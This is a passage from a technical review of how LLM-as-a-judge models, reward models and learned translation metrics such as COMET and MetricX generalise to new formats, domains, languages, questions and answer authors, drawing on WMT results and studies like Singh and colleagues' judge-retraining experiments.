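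On SALAD-Bench, however, Auto-J's accuracy rose from 71.8% with the general prompt to 86.9% with the safety prompt, which does not fit the team's conclusion that such prompts have no effect. The safety prompt also asked for a choice between the two answers, while the general prompt allowed a tie. The gain could therefore come from removing the tie option as well as from defining unsafe text.

The team then tried two common ways of improving a prompt, asking for reasoning before the verdict and including a few worked examples. When asked to reason first, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual output format, and their accuracy barely changed. GPT-3.5 did reason first, and its accuracy on PandaLM's test rose from 64.4% to 70.0%. Adding examples lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on the same test from 68.2% to 41.1% and left PandaLM's unchanged. It also lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 11 points, so examples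 can also harm judges that are not fine-tuned. JudgeLM and PandaLM's failure to reason first is better evidence that they no longer followed instructions outside their template.

### Is a fine-tuned judge just a classifier?

Huang and colleagues attribute all these results to fine-tuning on one task with one fixed prompt, which they say turns a language model into a task-specific classifier. Such a model can do little besides sort inputs into the categories it saw in training.

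To test the idea, they trained three new evaluators on each judge's training data. The first was the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, which wrote its verdict as text in the usual way. The second was Vicuna with its text output replaced by a new layer that could return only a label or a score. The third was DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller, with the same kind of layer. If judging drew on a large model's general abilities, DeBERTa should have done much worse than Vicuna.

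DeBERTa performed close to or slightly above the text-writing Vicuna on three of the four tests. On JudgeLM's test, the text-writing Vicuna scored 82.4%, the label-only Vicuna 82.2% and DeBERTa 81.3%. On PandaLM's test, DeBERTa was within a tenth of a point of the text-writing Vicuna, and on Prometheus's test its correlation was slightly higher. It fell well behind on Auto-J's test, at 31.7% against 47.6%, possibly because many of the inputs were too long for it to process in full.

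The trained evaluators also gave similar verdicts. On Prometheus's test, DeBERTa's scores had a correlation of 0.954 with the text-writing Vicuna's, compared with 0.630 for GPT-4's. The three trained evaluators agreed more closely with one another (0.95 to 0.98) than with the reference labels (0.81 to 0.85). They may have learned the same mistakes, but noise in the labels could also explain the difference. GPT-4 wrote the labels, and its scores vary, so models that learn the typical score for each kind of answer will agree with one another better than with any single label.

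The comparison shows that a small classifier can do well on tests drawn from the same source as the training data, so high scores on those tests are not evidence of broader ability. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning destroyed such ability, because the team compared the judges only with other companies' larger models and did not run Vicuna and LLaMA on the cross-tests before any judge training. The starting models may have had little of this ability to lose, since Vicuna mostly failed even to return a pair of scores before it was trained as JudgeLM.

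In the 2024 version only, Huang and colleagues also tested a DeBERTa classifier on LLMBar. It scored higher than all four judges on every misleading set, but reached only 26.9% on Neighbor. They suggested that a language model trained to write fluent text also comes to prefer it. If so, part of the bias existed before the models were trained as judges, and training on more varied tasks would not necessarily remove it. In that version they also proposed passing a judge's least confident verdicts to GPT-4, which the published version leaves out.

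### Newer judges

All four judges started from models released in 2023, and each was trained on one dataset with a narrow set of prompts. FLAMe and FARE, which were trained on many tasks and formats, improved on most of the tests their developers held out. The classifier explanation predicts this improvement, since it attributes poor generalisation to narrow training.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, tried to avoid the problem by training judging alongside ordinary conversation. They built their judge, RISE-Judge, in two stages, starting from a version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B that had not yet had its usual chat training.

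In the first stage, GPT-4o compared pairs of answers step by step, following randomly reworded instructions. The team kept a judgment only if GPT-4o picked the right answer with the pair shown in both orders, balanced the pairs by length, and added about one ordinary chat example for every four judgments. The team then trained the judge to imitate the resulting examples. The second stage used the harder pairs, on which GPT-4o had been wrong or inconsistent. The judge wrote six judgments of each pair, and the team trained it to prefer those that reached the right verdict over the others.

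On RewardBench, RISE-Judge scored 92.7%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the standard chat version of the same model, scored 87.0%, and GPT-4o scored 86.7%. With imitation training alone, RISE-Judge scored 87.7%, so most of the gain came from learning to tell good judgments from bad ones.

That may explain why reasoning had not helped JudgeLM. Huang and colleagues retrained JudgeLM to reason before scoring, using reasoning that OpenAI's o1-preview had written to fit existing scores. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to 78.0% on JudgeLM's test and from 85.6% to 72.4% on SALAD-Bench. JudgeLM had learned to copy justifications for a known score, while RISE-Judge learned which lines of reasoning led to correct verdicts. The two models also differ in size and age, so the comparison is only suggestive.

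RISE-Judge also kept its general skills, averaging 83.4 over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and conversation, compared with 83.1 for the standard chat version. Yu and colleagues say that judge training improved these skills, but they do not report the model's scores before that training, so their figures show only that it ended up level with the chat version.

RewardBench's "Chat Hard" category provides the best evidence of progress on the kind of problem LLMBar tests. Most of its pairs come from LLMBar, including the ordinary ones.

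| Accuracy (%) | Chat Hard | All of RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, general | 49.8 | 65.7 |
| RISE-Judge, 7B | 76.5 | 88.2 |
| Con-J, 7B judge | 80.3 | 87.1 |
| CompassJudger-1, 32B judge | 65.1 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, general | 76.1 | 87.0 |
| RISE-Judge, 32B | 83.3 | 92.7 |
| Self-taught evaluator, 70B judge | 85.1 | 90.0 |

Two judges with 7 billion parameters scored above 75%, so small judges do not necessarily prefer the polished wrong answer. Judges trained on a lot of data can still make this mistake. CompassJudger-1 was trained on 900,000 examples, over 20 times as many as the larger RISE-Judge, but scored 11 points below a general model of its own size on Chat Hard.

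Task format remains a weak point. RISE-Judge's score barely changed between an English prompt and two Chinese ones, but all three prompts used the same pairwise task. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is less consistent on open-ended questions and when scoring single answers. In *Learning to Align Multi-Faceted Evaluation*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) write that judges copying GPT-4's explanations adapt poorly to unseen instructions and are unreliable at checking constraints on quantity or structure. Singh and colleagues found that all the judges they trained lost some accuracy on unseen questions.

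### General-purpose models as the alternative

Huang and colleagues warn against using a fine-tuned judge as a general replacement for GPT-4. In their cross-tests, a large general model, whether open or closed, was the safer choice whenever the format was unfamiliar. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, did about as well as GPT-4 on three of the four tests and trailed it by five points on JudgeLM's test, where GPT-4 had supplied the labels.

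Those tests mostly concern everyday requests. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gave 19 general-purpose models the harder task of predicting which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

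The first scores were nearly useless as labels because researchers agreed with their colleagues' preferences only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, when the team kept only strongly confident judgments. For the final benchmark of 92 pairs, the team also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points. They then estimated human accuracy at 77% by comparing each label with scores from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion.

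The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. The other 18 scored within the range expected from guessing, which for 92 pairs is about 40% to 60% in 95% of cases. Fable 5's lead could also be due to chance, since the best of 19 independent guessers would typically score close to 60%. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which suggests some skill.

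Some of the models' errors resemble those of the fine-tuned judges. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, against the rubric's instructions. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. Paying too much attention to the request, which lowers a judge's accuracy on TASTE, is the opposite of the error that LLMBar's misleading pairs test for.

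Adding examples to the prompt helped no more reliably here than in Huang and colleagues' tests. When the prompt included the rubric and a set of researchers' past preferences, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached 66%, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations showed that they drew crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

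Models can still be good at research whose results they can check. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on a fixed problem and see the result of each. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time of the best human expert to reach the same score. TASTE offers no such feedback, and its labels are opinions that researchers formed in about six minutes per proposal, before discussion. A low score on TASTE could therefore reflect different taste as well as worse judgment.

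Baig and colleagues show that a general model's good performance on everyday requests is a poor predictor of its accuracy on expert work. They did not test any judge fine-tuned for the task, so their results give no reason to prefer a specialised one.

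## Translation metrics in new domains and languages

Learned evaluators have been tested on unfamiliar material for longest in machine translation. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly competition in which teams submit metrics, the organisers run them on the output of that year's translation systems, and human raters judge the same translations. The texts and systems change every year, and the languages often do too, so the results show how well metrics trained on earlier ratings perform under shifts that arise in practice.

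### Human ratings since 2008

The task description for WMT26 (2026) lists human ratings going back to 2008. In the early years, raters only ranked translations against one another. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the three methods that followed. One of these, direct assessment, was done mostly by non-experts, and its ratings cover nearly 50 language pairs.

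Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) relies on professional translators, who mark each error and assign it to a category such as accuracy, fluency or terminology. With the usual weights, a translation with two minor errors and one major error scores −7. MQM ratings began in 2020 and covered only seven language pairs by 2024.

Error Span Annotation (ESA), introduced in 2024, combines the two. Experts mark the errors and their severity, then give an overall score from 0 to 100.

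Because of this history, detailed expert ratings for training a learned metric exist for a few language pairs. A few dozen more pairs have rougher ratings, and the rest have none.

### How COMET learns from the ratings

COMET's vectors come from XLM-RoBERTa-large, a language model trained on text in many languages. The small network that converts them into a score starts with random or zero weights, so it learns about translation quality only from the ratings.

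Training starts with the plentiful direct assessments and then moves to the scarcer MQM ratings. Raters differ in strictness, and Zouhar and colleagues found training on the raw MQM scores very unstable, so they first had to put each rater's scores on a common scale. A variant called COMET-QE works without a reference.

Google's MetricX-25 follows a similar plan with a much larger language model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Its second stage mixes MQM ratings with direct assessments. Juraska and colleagues also added artificial examples of failures that are rare in the competition data, such as fluent text unrelated to the source.

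### A test on biomedical text

Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022), in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, tested metrics on four domains, including news, and urged researchers to stop using BLEU. They described metrics trained on human ratings as "not only better, but also robust to different domains". Zouhar and colleagues doubted the claim of robustness because the shared task often reuses its domains.

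To test the claim, they collected about 25,000 MQM judgments of biomedical translations in 11 language pairs. The texts were abstracts of academic papers, which 21 systems had translated for a 2021 competition. The abstracts shared less vocabulary with the four WMT domains (an average overlap of 0.436) than any of those domains shared with the others (0.486 to 0.582).

Linguists with medical experience rated the translations, and a single rater judged all the translations of a given document. The existing references were unreliable because non-native speakers or translation software might have written them, so the team commissioned new ones. A separate group marked errors in the new references, and other translators corrected them.

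A metric's correlation with human ratings on the new data is not directly comparable with its correlation on WMT data, because correlation depends on the translations in the test as well as on the metric. In the biomedical set, 72% of segments had no errors, compared with 45% in the WMT set, but the flawed segments were worse, with an average score of −7.6 instead of −4.1. Such differences could raise or lower a metric's correlation even if the metric is equally accurate on both sets.

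Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured each metric against a baseline on the same data:

gain = τ of the metric − average τ of BLEU, chrF and TER

The three baseline metrics compare the translation with the reference as strings of text. BLEU counts shared word sequences, chrF counts shared character sequences, and TER counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other. None has been tuned to a domain. The comparison between domains assumes that string matching works equally well in both, and that a given difference in τ always represents the same difference in performance.

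The learned metrics COMET, UniTE and BLEURT had a much smaller gain on biomedical text than on WMT text, and sometimes a negative one. BERTScore and Prism, which use pretrained language models but no human ratings, did not show this drop.

COMET was still the best metric on biomedical text in absolute terms, so the 2022 advice to prefer it to BLEU still holds. But the results contradict the claim that COMET is robust, at least if robustness means keeping most of its advantage in a new domain.

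### Why COMET lost its advantage

Zouhar and colleagues then retrained COMET on three language pairs to find out why it did worse on biomedical text. It was weaker there from the start. After one pass through the direct assessments, τ was 0.324 on WMT text and 0.282 on biomedical text. After eight further passes through the MQM ratings, the figures were 0.323 and 0.270. If COMET had started out as a good general metric and lost this ability as it specialised in WMT data, its biomedical score should have peaked early and then fallen sharply, but it fell only a little.

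Another possible explanation was that XLM-RoBERTa had been trained on too little biomedical text. Zouhar and colleagues trained it further on such text and rebuilt two metrics, BERTScore and COMET, on top of it. BERTScore improved but COMET did not, so they conclude that the ratings stage limited COMET.

Adding biomedical ratings to COMET's training did help:

| Biomedical judgments added | τ on biomedical text |
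|---|---|
| None | 0.287 |
| 1,000 | 0.313 |
| 6,000 | 0.328 |

The first 1,000 judgments produced more than half of the improvement. COMET's design can therefore handle biomedical text, and a fairly small number of expert judgments recovers part of the loss. However, the added judgments came from the same rating project as the test data, so COMET may also have learned how these raters mark errors.

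GEMBA and AutoMQM, which prompt a large language model to judge translations, also had a very large gap between the two domains. Neither has its own stage of training on ratings, so this result fits less well with the explanation that WMT ratings cause the gap. However, the companies behind the underlying models had not disclosed the training data, which might have included WMT material. The study also covers only one new domain and evaluates only single sentences.

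### The 2025 competition

The 2025 competition changed the languages and the type of source text as well as the domain. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 language pairs, many of them new to the competition, including English into Bhojpuri and Maasai. The organisers chose source texts that were hard to translate and used paragraph-length passages. About 20 translation systems took part in each language pair.

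The evaluators were tested at two levels. At the system level, an evaluator has to identify the better of two translation systems, and the measure accounts for how certain the evaluator and the raters are. At the segment level, it has to decide which of two translations of the same passage is better, or whether they are equally good. The table gives averages for the 14 language pairs with human references.

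| Evaluator | How it works | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | General model with a prompt | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | General model with a prompt | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | GPT-4.1 mini with a prompt | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Pretrained model, no ratings | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | String matching | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | String matching | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Learned metric | 0.711 | 0.530 |
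| COMET-22 | Learned metric | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Learned, sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Learned metric without a reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | Learned, sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The last row shows how well an evaluator can do without access to the translation. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it cannot tell systems apart. COMETKiwi-22, a leading metric in 2022, was barely better than Sentinel-src at the system level. It also did worse than Sentinel-cand, which is not given the source and so cannot check whether the meaning is right.

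Large general models ranked systems clearly better than learned metrics did. Size mattered, since Mistral-7B reached only 0.527 with the same kind of prompt as GPT-4.1. But at the segment level, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore led, the learned metrics were slightly behind, and most of the general models did poorly. The pattern was similar for English into Italian and Maasai, which had no references. There, GPT-4.1 beat MetricX-25 at the system level (0.725 to 0.583) but trailed it at the segment level (0.496 to 0.514).

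Ties may explain part of the general models' poor segment-level results. A judge that often gives several translations the same round number loses credit whenever the raters saw a difference. GEMBA-v2 offers some support for this. It scores each segment ten times and combines the results, which allows finer distinctions (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026, *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*). It did better at the segment level than GPT-4.1, a larger model from the same family, but its prompt was also different, so repeated scoring may not be the only reason.

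MetricX-25's results on one year's data were a poor guide to its results on the next. In Juraska and colleagues' tests on 2024 data, it reached 87.6% at the system level, averaged over nine language pairs with ESA ratings. On the 2025 data, it reached 71.1% by the same measure. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the drop does not measure a loss of skill, but string matching did better than MetricX-25 on the 2025 data, at nearly 79%.

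### Translations in the wrong language

The competition also exposed a failure that had not been an issue in earlier years. Some systems produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Others produced a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in the Latin script instead of the required Cyrillic. The automatic filter that chose systems for human evaluation did not flag any major problem.

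Lavie and colleagues tested whether evaluators could identify catastrophic translations, those that a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which is high only if an evaluator finds most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. They compared the evaluators with a second human rater.

| F1 (%) for translation from English into | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Estonian | Icelandic |
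|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98 | 78 | 86 | 24 | 46 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 19 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 23 | 54 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 84 | 58 | 55 | 14 | 41 |
| MetricX-25 | 77 | 37 | 49 | 15 | 42 |
| COMET-22 | 79 | 30 | 42 | 18 | 44 |
| Sentinel-src | 76 | 18 | 8 | 14 | 26 |

Scores for Arabic were high even for Sentinel-src, which reached 76% without access to the translations. Catastrophic translations were so common that an evaluator could do well by labelling nearly all translations catastrophic. MetricX-25 scored only one point more, even though its input can name the target dialect. The organisers also used the human ratings to choose the best cut-off for each evaluator, which inflates these scores.

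For Serbian, the general models detected far more of the problem than the learned metrics but still scored at least 12 points below the second rater. For Bhojpuri, the best evaluator was Polyic-3, a learned metric built much like COMET, which scored 67%. Claude 4 came behind it, and GPT-4.1 scored below COMETKiwi-22. The evaluators came much closer to the second rater in Estonian and Icelandic, where the wrong language was not the main problem, and GPT-4.1 scored higher than the second rater in Icelandic. The human scores were also low there, which means the two raters often disagreed about which translations were catastrophic.

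Lavie and colleagues add that learned metrics tend to pick up differences in translation quality between languages from their training data. If most past translations into a language were poor, a metric is likely to give new ones low scores, even if translation has since improved.

### Many changes at once

The 2025 results show that learned metrics can lose their lead over string matching under realistic conditions. The cause is unclear because several things changed at once. The texts were harder and longer than in earlier years, each language pair had fewer segments, and the languages and translation quality varied more.

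Lavie and colleagues could rule out or measure a few possible causes. Replacing the system-level measure with the simpler one used from 2021 to 2023 hardly changed the results. Excluding translation systems that had been tuned to automatic metrics raised COMET-22's score from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU but still well below GPT-4.1's 0.840.

Reference quality also mattered. The organisers compared two groups of language pairs: five in which raters had placed the human reference above every system, and three in which it ranked near the middle. With the weaker references, string-matching metrics, BERTScore and YiSi-1 had system-level scores 0.14 to 0.16 lower. COMET-22 scored only 0.04 lower, and several general models that did not use references scored 0.14 to 0.20 higher. The groups also contain different languages, so reference quality may not explain the whole difference.

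This finding raises a question about the biomedical study, which assumed that string matching works equally well in both domains. Zouhar and colleagues took great care over their new references. If these were better than the WMT references, string matching and BERTScore would have benefited more than COMET, and COMET's advantage would have shrunk even if it handled biomedical language well. Prompted judges that ignore the reference would also have done worse relative to string matching and BERTScore. The team found a similar pattern. The gain from adding biomedical ratings to COMET's training is stronger evidence of a domain problem than the comparison with string matching, because only the training changed, not the references.

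### The 2026 competition

The 2026 competition, WMT26, included more languages with little or no training data. It covered 21 language pairs, 11 of them new, including English into Northern Sámi, Ligurian and Ladin. Human raters now saw three translations of a passage at once. Translators no longer wrote the references from scratch; instead, people corrected machine translations, or references were selected automatically. If string-matching metrics do better or worse than in 2025, the new references could be the reason.

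The organisers presented their findings in October 2026. The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists them under a title that states the main result, "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *CompactQE*. They prompted open language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to score translations, mark the errors and suggest corrections in a single pass. At the system level, these models agreed with human judgments better than traditional neural metrics and fine-tuned models did. Small general models had been among the weakest judges in 2025, so the prompt may matter a good deal. Performance can still differ widely between languages when the overall result is good.

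*Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) shows how hard it is to build an evaluator for the new languages. Garland and Berger developed a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 using human ratings of translations from English into Chinese and German, then used it for all the other languages. They had no human ratings for Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, so they took 2,000 existing translations and damaged half by deleting words, inserting random ones or adding punctuation errors. They acknowledge that this is no real substitute for human ratings. Such a test can show whether a judge notices crude damage, but the errors of a modern translation system are usually subtler.

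Kim and colleagues' entry, FACET, shows how hard it is to interpret a judge's rankings without human ratings. FACET prompts GPT-4.1 mini three times, to check a translation's accuracy, fluency and consistency across the document. It needs no reference translation and no training on human ratings. Two language pairs, Czech into German and Czech into Vietnamese, included both a machine translation that people had corrected and a human translation written from scratch. In both pairs, FACET ranked the corrected machine translation first and the human translation fifteenth.

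Kim and colleagues suggest two explanations. The corrected translations may have been more polished, or the judge may favour text that stays close to the structure of the source and penalise a human translator's freer choices. Without human ratings, they could not decide between the two.

For Ladin, FACET ranked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B first and the human translation fifteenth, although the model's average rank over all 21 language pairs was 18.4. The model may be good at Ladin, but it is at least as likely that FACET could not distinguish good Ladin from bad.

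### Judges in languages with few resources

Researchers now use general language models to judge text in many languages, often with little evidence that the judgements are reliable. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (July 2026), a review, searched the titles and abstracts of a large archive of computational linguistics papers and found 650 papers on language models as judges. Only 49 of them also mentioned multilingual or low-resource settings, and 33 of those 49 used a model to evaluate text.

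The reviewers found that verdicts could change with the language of the prompt, and that judges often overestimated performance in low-resource languages. Lavie and colleagues, by contrast, describe learned metrics as likely to score translations in these languages too low. The two kinds of evaluator may therefore err in opposite directions, although the review covers many tasks besides translation.

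The papers also did little to check their judges against human labels. The review counts a paper as having compared its judge with human or other trusted labels even if it did so for only one of the languages it studied. Only one of the 33 papers combined verdicts from several different judges. Three of the four papers on safety or toxicity used JudgeLM, one of the judges that lost accuracy outside their usual format in Huang and colleagues' tests.

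Automatic judging is most attractive for languages with few qualified raters, which are also the languages where it is hardest to check. Some researchers have used a language model to check human translations into low-resource languages for errors. If the model is less proficient in the language than the translator, it may flag correct translations as errors.

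## Changing the authors, the questions and the preferences

The 2025 translation competition changed several things at once, whereas a controlled experiment changes only one part of the evaluator's input.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, ran an early experiment of this kind on a small reward model that compared summaries. With everything in English, the model picked the preferred summary 72.3% of the time. Machine translation into French, Spanish or German lowered accuracy to 70.3% when the team translated only the source text, 65.7% when they translated only the summaries, and 64.4% when they translated both. Translation may also have blurred the differences between the summaries, which would exaggerate the effect of changing their language. In another test, the team replaced words at random,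 and even a completely random source text lowered accuracy less than they expected. The model apparently judged summaries partly without reference to the source text.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model has its own output for the score. An implicit one is a by-product of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its score for an answer depends on how much likelier the model is to write that answer after the training than before:

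score = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

Here β is a constant. Both kinds were about equally accurate on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the implicit models did worse, with a mean drop in accuracy of 3% and a largest drop of 7%. They were also less accurate when the team changed only the source texts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the model that wrote the answers.

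### Judges trained on older models' answers

Singh and colleagues published a much larger experiment at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They treat a judge's input as a question drawn from one distribution and two answers drawn from another. New exams and users change the questions, while new language models change the answers.

To imitate the arrival of new models, they divided nine open models into a weak group and a strong group by how often each solved problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 competition-style mathematics problems. Each model made 20 attempts at every problem. The four weak models had solve rates between 0.17 and 0.26, and the five strong ones between 0.42 and 0.50. The strong models were generally newer but not always larger, since Qwen2.5-7B was in the strong group and the bigger Gemma 2 9B was in the weak one.

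Every pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognising the better author. The weak and strong test sets used identical questions, so a difference in the questions could not be mistaken for a difference in the answers. No judge trained on answers from its own base model.

The team trained judges from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, using example judgments from GPT-4o, some with the right verdict and some with the wrong one. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the judge to imitate the right judgments, with DPO, which trains it to prefer a right judgment to a wrong one, and with a combination of the two. Each mathematics training set contained 70,000 pairs. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, and reported results for two of the base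 models.

### Four differences in accuracy

Let A(weak → strong) be the accuracy of a judge trained on weak models' answers and tested on strong models' answers. The measures are then:

future-proofing = A(weak → strong) − A(weak → weak)

gain from retraining = A(strong → strong) − A(weak → strong)

backward compatibility = A(strong → weak) − A(weak → weak)

question generalisation = A(unseen questions) − A(seen questions)

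For question generalisation, the training and test answers come from the same group of models. The "seen" test uses questions from the training set with newly written answers.

The following accuracies are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Invented example | Tested on weak answers | Tested on strong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on weak answers | 60% | 55% |
| Trained on strong answers | 58% | 62% |

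Future-proofing is 55 − 60 = −5 points, so the older judge does worse on the newer models' answers. Retraining gains 62 − 55 = 7 points, and backward compatibility is 58 − 60 = −2 points. If the judge trained on weak answers scores 66% on new weak answers to its training questions, its question generalisation is 60 − 66 = −6 points.

### Results for stronger and weaker answers

The table gives the real differences on the mathematics data, in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies Singh and colleagues list. Guessing would score 25%, since a judge had to be right in both orders.

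| Judge | Future-proofing | Gain from retraining | Backward compatibility | Question generalisation, weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −4.9 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −4.6 |
| Ministral-8B, both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −4.7 |
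| Mistral-24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −4.7 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −8.0 |
| Mistral-24B, both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −5.5 |

Every judge trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones. Retraining on strong answers always helped, by up to 7.6 points, though judges trained with SFT alone gained at most 2. Judges trained on strong answers lost at most 3.3 points on weak ones, and three of the nine improved. A developer who retrains a judge for newer models can therefore usually keep using it on older ones.

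In their full list of accuracies, Singh and colleagues report the 7.6-point gain for Ministral-8B with the combined recipe, and a 4.4-point gain for the much larger Mistral-24B with DPO. Yet they attribute the 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B with DPO and conclude that larger judges gain more from new data. The mathematics results give little reason to think so.

The changes were smaller on MMLU-Pro. Judges trained on weak answers lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong ones, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that changing the author matters less on questions that mainly test knowledge than on mathematics, which requires long reasoning.

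### Are stronger models' mistakes harder to spot?

A judge could do worse on strong models' answers because the answers look unfamiliar, or because their mistakes are harder for any judge to find. The future-proofing measure cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

The base models' accuracies before judge training favour the second. On the mathematics data, Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.0 points lower on strong answers than on weak ones, Ministral-8B 4.7 points lower and Mistral-24B 2.7 points lower. Their average drop was 3.5 points, almost the same as the 3.6-point average for the nine judges trained on weak answers. The comparison is rough because the base models scored only 28–41%, and differences tend to shrink near the 25% expected from guessing.

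*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, measured the difficulty directly. Fifteen general-purpose models, none trained as judges, solved problems and checked one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern held in three subject areas and for nearly all the checkers. Problem difficulty did not explain it, because harder problems did not consistently make wrong solutions harder to reject.

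Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. Strong models tend to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The resulting solution is wrong but well organised, with fewer signs of error for a checker to notice.

The gain from retraining is better evidence that familiarity also matters, because it compares two judges on the same answers. On weak answers, judges trained on strong answers scored about a point lower on average than judges trained on weak ones, so they were not simply better at judging everything. Eight of these nine judges also did better on strong answers than on weak ones, even though the mistakes in strong answers are subtler.

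Authors differ in more than strength. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested how well judges assess the novelty of research ideas. The researchers kept one set of ideas fixed and had five models from Anthropic and OpenAI write the ideas to compare them with. Ideas from GPT-5 lowered the judges' performance about as much as ideas from the newer GPT-5.4. The researchers warn that a judge that looks reliable on one author's ideas can get the order backwards on another's, so testing with only human-written ideas or ideas from a single model is not enough.

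*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. For 200 questions, the researchers replaced flawed answers written by GPT-4o with new ones from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new answers contained the same types of error, and the errors were about as subtle. The ranking of seven judges stayed mostly the same, except on answers that left out something the question required, where the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.25. That comparison used just 50 questions, and the judges' scores were too close to rank them reliably. A developer might therefore be able to choose the best of several judges using answers written by one model, even if the judges' accuracy differs on another model's answers.

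### New questions had a clearer effect

Singh and colleagues tested each judge on new answers to questions from its training set and on answers to questions outside that set. On the mathematics data, 17 of the 18 results were lower for unseen questions. The average drop was 4.9 points, and the largest was 10.2, for Mistral-24B trained on strong answers with the combined recipe. All 12 results on MMLU-Pro were lower too, by 1.1 to 4.5 points.

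Before judge training, the base models' mathematics scores differed by an average of only 0.3 points between the two sets of questions. The unseen questions were therefore not noticeably harder, and the gap after training came from the training itself.

The judges may have learned the answers to their training problems, or the common mistakes on them. Zhou and colleagues observed that models checking a solution often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, in 39.1% of the cases where the checker rejected a correct solution, it had made a mistake in its own. A judge trained on a problem is more likely to solve it correctly, which would help it judge new answers to that problem but not answers to other problems.

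This matters for benchmarks that reuse their questions, because a judge trained on those questions can be more accurate on them than on new ones, even when all the answers are new. Still, most of what the judges learned carried over to unseen questions. Mistral-24B scored 40.8% on weak answers to unseen questions before training and 71.4% after training on weak answers with the combined recipe. The unseen questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so this experiment tests a much smaller change than the experiments on held-out tasks.

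### Updating an old judge

Retraining judges from scratch for every new generation of models takes a lot of compute. Singh and colleagues therefore took judges already trained for three passes on weak answers and trained them for one more pass on strong answers. They did this only with DPO and only on the mathematics data.

| Accuracy on unseen questions (%) | Weak answers only | Weak, then strong | Strong answers only |
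|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, tested on strong answers | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B, tested on strong answers | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B, tested on strong answers | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |
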